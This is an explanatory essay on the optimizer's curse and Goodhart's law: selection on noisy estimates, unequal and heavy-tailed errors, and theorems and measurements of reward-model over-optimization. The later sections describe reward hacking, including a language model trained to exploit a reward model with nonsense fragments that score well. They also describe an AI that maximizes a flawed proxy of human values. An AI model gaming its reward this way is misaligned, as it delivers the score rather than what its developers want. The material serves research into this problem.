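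Eliasson and Fosgerau also propose a check that uses only completed projects. If projects were selected on their forecasts and errors simply add to true values, the overestimates should be largest for the projects with the lowest true values, since a poor project needs a large positive error to win approval. This pattern wouldn't appear if there were no selection and every forecast were too high by the same amount. However, bad luck during construction can also produce the pattern, because it lowers a project's payoff and so widens the gap from the forecast.

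### Goodhart's law

The estimates so far have been attempts to measure the true value itself. People often optimize a *proxy* instead, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Schools care about education but measure test scores, and IBM once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. This became known as *Goodhart's law*, and people now use the name for several different problems.

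Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants of the law. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse is the case where the proxy is an estimate and the goal is the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but the option with the highest proxy may still be a good choice. In a simple example that Arbital credits to Garrabrant, the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated. The option with the highest proxy will probably fall short of its score, but it is still the best available choice.

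In the *extremal* variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose a warehouse of x thousand square meters is worth 2x − 0.1x² million, and a company has only built warehouses of up to 2,000 square meters. In that range, the simpler formula 2x overestimates the value by at most 0.4 million. But a program that uses this formula to choose a size up to 20,000 square meters will choose the largest, which has an estimated value of 40 million and a true value of zero. The best size is 10,000 square meters, which is worth 10 million.

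This error is systematic. A hundred teams that fitted a straight line to the same records would all overestimate the largest warehouse, so averaging their estimates wouldn't help. The estimate is also conditionally biased. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the relationship itself changes. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for.

The other two variants involve somebody's actions. In the *causal* variant, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal, as when a company builds so many windmills in a windy area that they slow the wind. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with different goals exploit the measure, as when a programmer paid by the line pads a program to earn more.

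### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Suppose people try to give an AI system their values, V, but it ends up with an imperfect version, U. As Arbital explains, a powerful search for high U will tend to find places where U exceeds V, even if U is a good guide to V in most places. This requires no hostile intention, because an error in U is one way to get a very high value of U. A more powerful system can also find smaller flaws.

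Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. It might produce vast numbers of molecule-sized smiley faces and almost no happiness. If it maximized happiness instead, it would still produce more smiles than usual, but only a tiny fraction of the number possible. He sees this asymmetry as a hint about when Goodhart's curse applies, but leaves the exact conditions open. In Garrabrant's example, selecting on the proxy works well, so a gap between proxy and goal isn't enough to make the result bad.

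### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail when there is no estimation error. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth gives an example in which people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so the true value is x + y. Limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

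Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so people maximize happiness alone, starting from 3 of each. At first, happiness can rise to 3.58 using spare resources, which brings the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, happiness can rise only if beauty falls. At the end of the search, beauty is zero and happiness is about 4.25, so the total is well below the initial 6.

The final proxy score and the true value are both 4.25, so somebody who took the score as an estimate of total value wouldn't be disappointed. The regret is still about 2.4. Measuring happiness more accurately or correcting the scores for luck wouldn't change that, because every measurement of happiness was already free of error.

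Neth builds on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020). If everything of value uses up limited resources, maximizing a proxy pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, one could reduce it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy further.

This doesn't always leave people worse off. If they start with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth shows that the final result is worse than the starting point if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. This condition holds when the example starts with 3 units of each, but not with 2.

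The theorem describes the end of the search, not how soon the harm begins. Neth suggests people could stop when they notice things getting worse. In the example, they would have to notice the loss of beauty themselves, because the happiness score keeps rising until the end.

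## Why poorly understood options reach the top of a ranking

If several options are equally good and all have the same error size, each is equally likely to rank first. In practice, error sizes differ, and the options that analysts understand least rank first far more often than they would if error sizes were equal. In the executive's table of three projects, the innovative investment had the largest error size, and it came first.

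### Ninety familiar projects and ten unfamiliar ones

Suppose a company ranks 100 projects that are all worth zero. Ninety are familiar, and their estimates have an error size of 1. The other ten are unfamiliar, and their estimates have an error size of 3. All the errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero. The table shows the average number of projects of each kind with estimates above a given level.

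| Estimate above | Familiar projects (of 90) | Unfamiliar projects (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.9 |

A familiar project's estimate exceeds 3 only when the error is more than three standard deviations, which happens one time in 740. For an unfamiliar project, an error of more than one standard deviation is enough, and that happens about one time in six. As a result, although familiar projects outnumber unfamiliar ones almost four to one among estimates above 1, unfamiliar projects outnumber familiar ones thirteen to one among estimates above 3.

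The chance that an unfamiliar project comes first can be worked out as follows:

1. The highest of the 90 familiar estimates averages 2.47.
2. An unfamiliar estimate falls below 2.47 if its error is less than 0.82 standard deviations, which has a probability of 79.5%.
3. All ten unfamiliar estimates fall below 2.47 with probability 0.795¹⁰, or about 10%.
4. The highest familiar estimate isn't always 2.47. Averaging over all the values it could take raises the 10% to 11%.

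An unfamiliar project therefore ranks first 89% of the time, although only 10 of the 100 projects are unfamiliar. The top estimate averages 4.7, compared with 2.5 if all the projects were familiar. If the unfamiliar projects had an error size of 2, one of them would still rank first about two thirds of the time. Even a single project with an error size of 3 would rank first about one time in five against 99 familiar ones.

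The errors are symmetrical, so an unfamiliar project also comes last 89% of the time, with an estimate that is far too low. But the company funds the project at the top and ignores the one at the bottom, so the two errors don't cancel out in its results. Someone who saw only the top five would probably conclude that unfamiliar projects are good investments, while someone who saw the whole ranking would notice them at both ends and might suspect that the estimates were noisy.

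### Small schools and small counties

Small places tend to fill both the top and the bottom of public league tables. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traces this to a formula that Abraham de Moivre described in 1730. If individual measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. A school's average score then has a standard deviation of 5 points if it has 400 pupils, and 20 points if it has 25.

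One of Wainer's examples is a map of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The tenth of counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural and lie mainly in the Midwest, South and West. The tenth with the highest rates are also mostly rural and in the same regions, often right next to the low-rate ones, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. In a county of 100 people, one death can move it from the lowest category to among the highest. Rates in small counties ranged from 0 to 20 per 100,000 people, while the largest counties all had rates of about 5.

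Wainer and Harris Zwerling also looked at fifth-grade scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. If size had nothing to do with scores, the smallest 3% of schools should have made up one or two of the top 50, but they made up six. They also made up nine of the bottom 50, and across all the schools, size was almost unrelated to average score.

Supporters of small schools had pointed to the many small schools among the high performers. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, which had given about $1.7 billion to education projects by 2001, paid for large high schools to split into smaller ones. In 2005 it announced it was moving away from this approach. Wainer found that 11th graders at larger schools did better on average, perhaps because a large high school can offer more courses and more specialized teachers.

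Wainer attributes the whole episode to ignorance of de Moivre's formula, which is probably too strong. He mentions that people made many other claims for small schools but examines only the one about test scores. Small schools might also vary more in real quality than large ones, since one excellent or terrible teacher affects a larger share of the pupils. A single year's ranking can't separate those real differences from luck.

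Rankings of improvement have the same problem. In a message quoted on Gelman's blog (2005), the economist Alex Tabarrok explains that small shifts in pupil intake make score changes vary much more at small schools, so small schools will show some of the largest gains. Gelman found it scary that governments might base policies on the highest-ranking cases without considering sample size. He wasn't surprised, though, because most of his students got the cancer example wrong every year.

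### Where the large errors come from

The estimate for a small school has a large error because the school has few pupils. Estimates for unfamiliar options can have large errors for other reasons. Some of these errors are random, so another team of analysts would probably make different ones. Others are systematic, and every team using the same method would repeat them.

An estimate based on few observations tends to have a larger random error. By de Moivre's formula, the typical error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If a company has records of 100 plant refits but only 4 projects of a new kind, and both kinds vary equally, the typical error in its estimated average is five times as large for the new kind as for the refits.

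Estimates for options outside the range of past experience contain both random and systematic error. Suppose a company has only built warehouses of up to 2,000 square meters and assumes that value rises in a straight line with size. If chance variation in its records makes the line too steep by 0.1 million per thousand square meters, the estimate is too high by 0.2 million for a warehouse of 2,000 square meters and by 2 million for one of 20,000. This error is random because different records would have given a different slope. The straight-line assumption adds a systematic error, which in this example is 40 million at 20,000 square meters. An AI system that plans with a learned model can have the same problem when it considers actions unlike any in its training data.

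Analysts can estimate the cost of a plant refit from earlier refits. For something nobody has tried, they have to make more assumptions, such as the market size, market share, price and completion date, and multiply the results together. If the factors are independent and each has an error size of 30%, the product of four has an error size of about 64%, and the product of nine about 108%. These errors are random if each team makes its own guesses, but systematic if all the teams take a figure from the same industry report or everybody is hopeful about new technology.

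**The number of unfamiliar options.** Most options in a wide search are unfamiliar, because people have only tried so many things. If a design has ten features with ten possible settings each, there are 10 billion versions, and a company that has built a hundred of them knows very little about most of the rest. Adding unfamiliar options gives large errors more chances to occur, even though it doesn't make any one estimate worse. In the example of 100 projects, increasing the number of unfamiliar projects from 10 to 1,000 while keeping the 90 familiar ones raises the average winning estimate from 4.7 to 9.7. A wider search is also more likely to include an option with a very large systematic error, such as the warehouse of 20,000 square meters.

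An estimate that is 40 million too high will probably rank first whether the error is random or systematic. But if the company averages more studies to fix the problem, it will reduce random errors but not errors that all the studies share, as with the AI judges in Arbuzov's leaderboard example.

Smith and Winkler's remedy lowers a high estimate more when its likely error is larger. To use it, analysts need to know roughly how large the errors are, which may be hard to judge for an unfamiliar option.

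### When the best performers are not the most able

The 100 projects were all worth the same, so picking an unfamiliar one did no harm. When options differ in value, a higher score usually still indicates a better option, though it exaggerates how much better. But in 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the very highest performers can be less able on average than those just below them.

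Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain when the highest performers have less merit on average than the next tier. In Denrell and Liu's model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds on itself, as when a song that enters the charts gets more airplay and therefore sells more. The top performers have less merit if this reinforcement is strong, differs between performers, and varies more widely than merit does. They then tend to be the ones whose early luck was reinforced most. Performers in the next tier had less of this help, so their success is better evidence of merit. In effect, performers have errors of different sizes, and those with the largest errors are overrepresented at the top.

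A simple calculation shows how unequal errors can have this effect. Suppose half of all performers have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and that a performer's score is skill plus luck. To score above some level c, a skilled performer needs luck above c − 1, while an unskilled one needs luck above c. So the share of skilled performers among those who score above c is

P(luck > c − 1) / [P(luck > c − 1) + P(luck > c)],

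where P stands for probability. The table gives this share for three kinds of luck. In the "mixed" column, luck is normal for everyone, but its standard deviation is 1 for nine performers in ten and 3 for the tenth, regardless of skill. The last column uses a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often.

| Score above | Normal luck, size 1 | Mixed sizes, 1 and 3 | Cauchy luck |
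|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 80% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 65% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% | 53% |

When everyone's errors are normally distributed with the same spread, a higher score is always better evidence of skill. In the mixed column, 80% of those who score above 2 are skilled, but only 65% of those who score above 4. Nearly everyone who scores above 4 has the larger error spread, and for them one extra point of skill makes less difference. The skilled share rises again at still higher scores, because almost everyone there has the same error spread.

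With Cauchy luck, the share keeps falling toward 50%, which is what one would get by picking performers at random. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, prove exactly when this happens in a model where everyone's luck comes from the same distribution. The share returns to 50% at very high scores if and only if the distribution is *long-tailed*, meaning that for any fixed y, the ratio

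P(luck > c + y) / P(luck > c)

approaches 1 as c increases. In other words, someone whose luck exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by another point as well. At that level, the point that skill adds to a score hardly affects who reaches it. The Cauchy, log-normal and Pareto distributions are long-tailed, but the normal distribution isn't. Extreme values can also be more common than under a normal distribution without causing a reversal. With the Laplace distribution, for example, the share of skilled performers rises and then levels off.

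Denrell and colleagues also simulated an industry of 50 firms. In every period, the worst-performing 10% left and new firms replaced them. Each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it. When luck was normally distributed, the proportion of skilled firms rose over time. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, the proportion rose at first and then fell back to about half, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. The proportion did not fall when firms drew new luck every period, because survival then depended on many draws instead of one.

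There is less evidence that this happens outside models. Liu and Tsay cite a study by Liu of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 ranked between 40 and 45 on average with their next single. Those that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. That fits the model, but the next single's rank isn't a direct measure of talent because it also depends on fashion and promotion, and a famous act may behave differently after a big hit.

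In their own survey, Liu and Tsay asked academics to pick the better paper from pairs of well-known papers in management and psychology. Papers with more citations generally got more votes, with correlations of 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology. In management, votes dipped for papers with about 250 to 400 citations, but the most cited papers did well. Liu and Tsay suggest that reinforcement is strong within an academic field but about equally strong for everyone in it, so a paper needs both merit and early luck to reach the very top. They acknowledge that the choice of papers or participants might also explain the dip. The survey suggests that luck can play a strong role without making the top performers worse than the next tier.

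### When the uncertain options are also worse

In the table, skill had nothing to do with error size. The results are much worse if the options with the largest errors also tend to have the lowest true values. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have an error size of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have an error size of $100. Someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will probably take one of the bad ones. With independent normal errors, the probability works out as follows:

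1. The highest of five standard normal draws averages 1.16, so the highest estimate among the good actions averages 10 + 2 × 1.16, or about $12.30.
2. For a bad action to beat that, its estimate has to be at least $32.30 too high. That is only 0.32 of its error size, so it happens 37% of the time.
3. All five bad actions fall short with probability 0.63⁵, which is about 10%.

One of the bad actions therefore ranks first about 90% of the time. The chosen action returns 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −$17 on average, although its estimate averages about $99. Choosing at random would do better, averaging −$5.

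This depends on the errors being large compared with the differences in true value. If the bad actions had an error size of $10 instead of $100, one of them would need an error of more than three standard deviations to win, which would happen only about one time in 300.

With enough competitors, however, almost any difference in error size eventually outweighs a difference in true value. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by James March in which many firms compete for first place, and each draws its performance from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. As the number of firms grows without limit, the winner is likely to be the one with the highest standard deviation, whatever its mean.

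In Arbital's example, a good action needs an error of 495 standard deviations to reach an estimate of $1,000, while a bad action needs only 10.2. Doubling the good action's value from $10 to $20 would reduce the 495 to 490, which makes no practical difference. As the number of options grows, the highest estimate rises, and the options' means matter less in determining which one ranks first.

Firms that know this have a reason to take risks. A firm with low average performance is unlikely to finish first by playing safe, but it might by gambling. Liu and Tsay give the example of Wall Street analysts who make wild forecasts and occasionally predict the next big thing. An analyst who made one such correct prediction may simply make more extreme forecasts than others.

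### A trader who asks for too many forecasts

*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, an online essay, simulates a search in which more effort eventually makes the result worse. A stock trader named Veronica must choose when in the month to sell. Her computer picks random moments and forecasts the profit from selling at each. Each forecast is slow, so she collects a limited number and sells at the moment with the highest forecast.

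If a seller's forecasts are perfect, having more of them can only help her. With one forecast, she has nothing to compare it with, so her choice is random. With five, she usually sells fairly close to the best moment, and with many more, very close.

The essay then adds noise to the computer's forecasts that is zero on average but grows the further ahead it forecasts. Over 1,000 runs, the trader's choices fall into two clusters, one around the best moment and another late in the month, where the noise is greatest. She is drawn to late moments whose forecasts are far too high, and equally large errors in the other direction don't offset this, because she never considers selling at those moments. As she asks for more forecasts, her average profit falls, eventually below what she would have earned by picking a moment at random.

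Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling at the best moment, early in the month, earns 10, and the computer forecasts this almost exactly. Selling late earns 2, and late forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 4. A late forecast has to be more than two standard deviations too high to beat 10, which happens about one time in 44. With 3 late forecasts, the chance that at least one beats 10 is about 7%. With 10 late forecasts, the chance is about 21%, with 30 it is about 50%, and with 100 it is about 90%.

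The first few forecasts are useful because the trader may not have found the early peak yet. Once she has found it, further forecasts can't improve on 10, but each forecast for late in the month is another chance to be misled. With enough forecasts, she nearly always sells late and earns 2. That is worse than selling at a random moment if the average moment earns more than 2.

The essay uses a profit curve chosen for ease of demonstration, and the result depends on it. The best time to sell comes early, when forecasts are accurate, and the times with the noisiest forecasts are poor times to sell. If selling late earned as much as selling early, extra forecasts would still increase the trader's disappointment, but they wouldn't reduce her profit.

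## When the curse leads to a worse choice

A trader who earns the same profit either way has little reason to care that it fell short of a forecast. Some people conclude that the optimizer's curse is harmless in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. People receive the true value of what they choose, so a wrong estimate costs them nothing in itself.
2. They use the estimates only to rank the options.
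3. The option with the highest estimate is the best choice anyone could make with the information available.
4. So overestimating it does no harm.

In one version of the argument, a machine compares options two at a time and reports which is better, without assigning a value to either. Its choices can't turn out worse than it estimated, because it makes no estimates. If it makes the same choices as a machine that does assign values, a buyer has no reason to prefer one machine to the other.

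The first step is right as long as nobody has already spent or promised the money. The second and third are right only in some cases.

### Where the argument holds

Suppose a company's projects break even on average, and their true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 million. This distribution is the *prior*, what the executive knows about true values before she sees any estimates. The errors in the estimates are also normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 million. As in the example of regression to the mean, a project's *posterior mean*, its average true value given its estimate, is exactly half the estimate. Halving every estimate doesn't change their order, so the project with the highest estimate also has the highest posterior mean, and the executive is right to choose it.

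With 100 projects, the highest estimate averages about 3.5 million, and the true value of the chosen project averages about 1.8 million. The project falls short of its estimate by an average of 1.8 million, but one chosen at random would have earned her nothing on average. The table gives rounded averages, in millions, for different numbers of projects.

| Number of projects | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best true value | Regret |
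|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10 billion | 9.12 | 4.56 | 6.45 | 1.89 |

A longer list increases both disappointment and regret, but the company also earns more. Regret increases because the best project on a longer list is better, and the executive can't tell which one it is. No way of choosing from these estimates would do better on average than taking the highest. Disappointment is therefore a poor measure of harm, and so is regret, because it includes unavoidable losses. The avoidable harm is the difference between what she earned and what she could have earned by making better use of the same information.

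### An alternative whose value she knows

Now suppose the company can also refit one of its plants, and has done this so often that the executive knows a refit is worth 2.5 million. Of the 100 new projects, the one with the highest estimate has an estimate of about 3.5 million but is worth only about 1.8 million on average. An executive who trusts the estimate will choose that project over the refit and lose about 0.7 million on average.

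This mistake is very common if she compares the raw figures. The highest of 100 estimates exceeds 2.5 million 98% of the time, so she nearly always gives up the refit. She should give it up only if the winner's posterior mean exceeds 2.5 million, which requires an estimate above 5 million and happens only 2% of the time.

The third step of the argument fails here because the refit's estimate has no error and the new projects' estimates do. This is an extreme case of the unequal errors that push poorly understood options up a ranking. The machine that only compares pairs can make the same mistake without producing a number. If it compares raw estimates, it will wrongly place the new project above the refit. If its comparisons allow for the size of the errors, it will choose correctly, but so would a machine that assigned numbers and made the same allowance.

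The overestimate doesn't always change the decision. If the refit were worth 1 million, the new project would still be the better choice, and if it were worth 4 million, the executive would usually keep the refit. She makes the worse choice when the refit's value lies between the winning project's posterior mean and that project's estimate. Comparing more projects widens this range, from about 1.1 million with 10 projects to about 1.8 million with 100.

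As a result, searching more can first reduce what she earns and then increase it. Suppose she takes the best-looking new project whenever its estimate exceeds 2.5 million, and otherwise does the refit. If she evaluates one new project, she earns 2.46 million on average, because she usually does the refit. With 10 projects she earns 2.2 million, and with 100 only 1.8 million. With 1,000 she earns 2.3 million, and with 10,000 about 2.7 million, because the best-looking of that many projects really is better than the refit on average. If she had compared the refit with half of each estimate, she would never have averaged less than 2.5 million.

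### Thresholds and budgets

Many organizations approve every project whose estimated value is above a fixed threshold. Suppose the company requires at least 2 million, because smaller projects aren't worth the managers' time. About 8 of the 100 new projects will have estimates above that. Their estimates average 2.6 million but their true values average only 1.3 million, so the typical approved project should have been turned down. To approve only projects with an expected value of at least 2 million, the company would have to require an estimate of 4 million, and it would then approve about one project in 430.

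Closures have the opposite problem. Suppose the company applies the same kind of analysis to its existing plants, which also break even on average, and closes any with an estimated loss of more than 2 million. Their true losses will average only 1.3 million, so some of those plants should have stayed open.

Even if the executive chooses the best project, she may spend too much on it if she bases her spending on an overestimate. Suppose she can run the project at any scale x, and it earns μx million but costs x²/2 million, because each further expansion is more expensive. The most profitable scale is x = μ. If she estimates μ at 3.6 but its true value is 1.8, she will choose a scale of 3.6. The project will then earn 6.48 million and cost the same amount, leaving no profit. At a scale of 1.8, it would have made a profit of 1.62 million.

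The curse can also lead to overspending on the search. Going from 10 projects to 100 raises the winner's estimate by about 1.4 million but its true value by only about 0.7 million. If evaluating the extra 90 projects costs 1 million, it will seem worthwhile but actually lose money.

In all these cases, the executive uses the estimate for something other than ranking similar projects. The second step of the argument assumes she never does this, but people who commission an estimate in dollars usually want to know more than which option ranks first.

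### When an extreme estimate is mostly error

The winner's true value kept rising with the number of projects because the errors were normally distributed. It may not keep rising if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.

The next table shows the average true value of a project with a given estimate. The true values are again normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.73 in both columns, but in the last column they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

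| Estimate | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, a higher estimate always indicates a better project. With heavy-tailed errors, a project estimated at 3 is better on average than one estimated at 10, and a project estimated at 100 is hardly better than one picked at random. The executive would do better to choose a project with a moderately high estimate than the one with the highest.

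The difference comes from how an estimate is most likely to reach an extreme value. Under a normal distribution, each additional unit is harder to reach than the one before, so a very high estimate is more likely to combine a fairly large error with a fairly high true value than to come from an enormous error alone. With heavy-tailed errors, as with the Cauchy luck in the example of skilled and unskilled performers, almost all projects estimated at 100 are ordinary ones with an enormous error.

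*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The theorems describe how the average true value of options whose estimates exceed some level t changes as t increases. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value and that true values have a finite mean.

- The average true value grows without limit if true values have no upper bound and P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) approaches 0. Normal errors meet this condition.
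- The average true value falls back to the average of all options if errors are heavy-tailed and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. The exact condition on the errors is that they are *subexponential*, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.

To prove the second result, they divide the ways of exceeding t into four cases:

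1. The true value is very low. The error then has to be even larger than t, which is unlikely.
2. The true value is ordinary. The error has to be close to t, and whether it must be slightly above or slightly below makes almost no difference to its probability.
3. The true value and the error are both moderately large. This is less likely than a single enormous error.
4. The true value is itself close to t. This is also less likely, because true values have the lighter tail.

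Nearly all the probability is in the second case. Options with ordinary true values are all about equally likely to have an error large enough to push their estimates above t, so the options with estimates above t have almost the same distribution of true values as the whole list. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is only as bad as not searching.

Developers who train language models to produce high-scoring outputs usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior, hoping to keep the scores reliable. The paper proves that this penalty may not help if the scores have heavy-tailed errors. A slight increase in how often the model produces rare outputs with enormous scoring errors can raise its average score by any amount while barely changing its behavior.

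### Useless and harmful searches

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two ways that selecting for a high estimate can fail. In the *weak* form, further selection is useless because estimates and true values are no longer correlated among the top options. In the *strong* form, it is harmful because the correlation becomes negative, so the options with the highest estimates tend to be worse than those just below them. Which form occurs depends on the tails of the distributions.

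| True values | Errors | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls toward zero, but extremely slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average true value rises to a plateau and stays there |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average true value rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
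| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation becomes negative |

Under a *power law*, the probability of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size. The fourth row shows that heavy-tailed errors aren't a problem if true values have a heavier tail. For instance, if a few start-ups become worth thousands of times more than the rest and valuation errors are less extreme, a very high valuation is usually deserved.

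The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, errors above a high level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose errors above any level x exceed it by two thirds of x on average, and the executive considers only options with estimates above 10. An option worth 1 passes only if its error is at least 9, and its estimate then averages 16. A worthless option needs an error of at least 10, so its estimate averages 16.7 when it passes. Among the options that pass, the worthless ones therefore have higher estimates on average.

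Strict selection can fail even when estimates and true values are highly correlated across all options. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples with power-law errors, the correlation is above 0.9999, and strict enough selection still loses the entire gain. They suggest a rough rule that, with such errors, selecting the top 14% needs a correlation of about 0.99 and selecting the top 1% needs 0.99995. Selection stricter than this may start to reduce the average true value, but it may still be much better than choosing at random.

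If all the errors come from the same distribution and don't depend on true values, picking the option with the highest estimate does at least as well on average as choosing at random. Adding a point to an option's true value adds a point to its estimate, which can't lower its chance of being chosen, so better options are at least as likely to be chosen as worse ones. Under these conditions, a search is harmful only in the sense that it does worse than a shorter search would have done.

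### When errors depend on the true value

When errors are not independent of true values, the result can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true values range from zero down to minus infinity, and worse options have errors with heavier tails. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Yet at every true value, the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation, so an analyst who checked for bias and compared standard deviations would find nothing wrong. The theorem shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common.

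Normal errors can also cause trouble if they depend on true values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An option without error can reach an estimate of 10 only if it is truly worth 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. An option worth 1 needs an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Almost all very high estimates therefore belong to mediocre options, and the winner's true value eventually stops rising as the search continues. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the higher the estimate, the more likely an option worth 1 is to reach it compared with an option worth 0. Their conclusion that the gain is limited still holds.

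*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for true values with an upper and a lower limit. If errors are normally distributed but their size depends on the true value, the winner of a very long search will have the true value at which errors are largest. If the worst options have the largest errors, the winner will be one of the worst options.

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of options grows without limit, and a real search may stop long before the winner's true value starts to fall. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 options with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, the winner's true value clearly peaked and then declined. With 30, it was still rising at 512 options, although in theory it must eventually fall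 back to the average.

### What researchers have measured

Developers often score a language model's outputs with a *reward model*, which they train to predict people's judgments of which outputs are better. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, picking the highest-scoring output from a very large number could be pointless.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with two openly available reward models, which had about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores for random text, which were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with extreme scores using an optimization program, but the highest scores it found were modest. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed, but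 acknowledged that the errors probably weren't independent of true quality and that a stronger search might find more extreme scores.

Both reward models are now old, but later work found similar results in ordinary use. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. They also trained a language model to exploit a newer reward model by producing fragments that score well even if they make no sense. With the usual penalty for changing behavior, high scores became much more common than under a normal distribution. Scores from the exploited reward model kept rising, while scores from a second reward model rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on typical outputs and still have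 a heavy tail on the outputs that an optimizer finds.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tails of reward scores for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found large differences between prompts. However, the scores have a fixed maximum, and the paper calls a tail "heavy" if many responses score close to it, so the finding doesn't show that enormous errors are common.

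These three papers measured the distribution of scores, whereas the theorems are about errors. Light-tailed scores don't rule out a harmful search, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers to each problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, a wrong answer will eventually come first in a large enough sample. Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong answers catch up when the number of answers reaches about

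N = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the difference between the two average scores and s is the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.4, this happens at about 23 answers. If s is 0.2, it takes about 270,000. A small mistake in measuring the spread can therefore make a dangerous search look safe.

Gui and colleagues directly compared scores with correctness in 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than responses in general. The researchers also tried to predict where limiting the number of responses would improve results. The spread of the top scores predicted this worse than guessing, while the correctness of the top-scoring responses predicted it very well. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which measures how often a reward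 model scores a correct response above a wrong one, predicted it about as well as the correctness of the top-scoring responses did.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that a developer's stated objective never fully captures what the developer wants, and that training never fully achieves that objective. Drawing on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, they conclude that harmful over-optimization is plausibly the default, and that nobody can tell in advance where it will begin. They therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize such systems.

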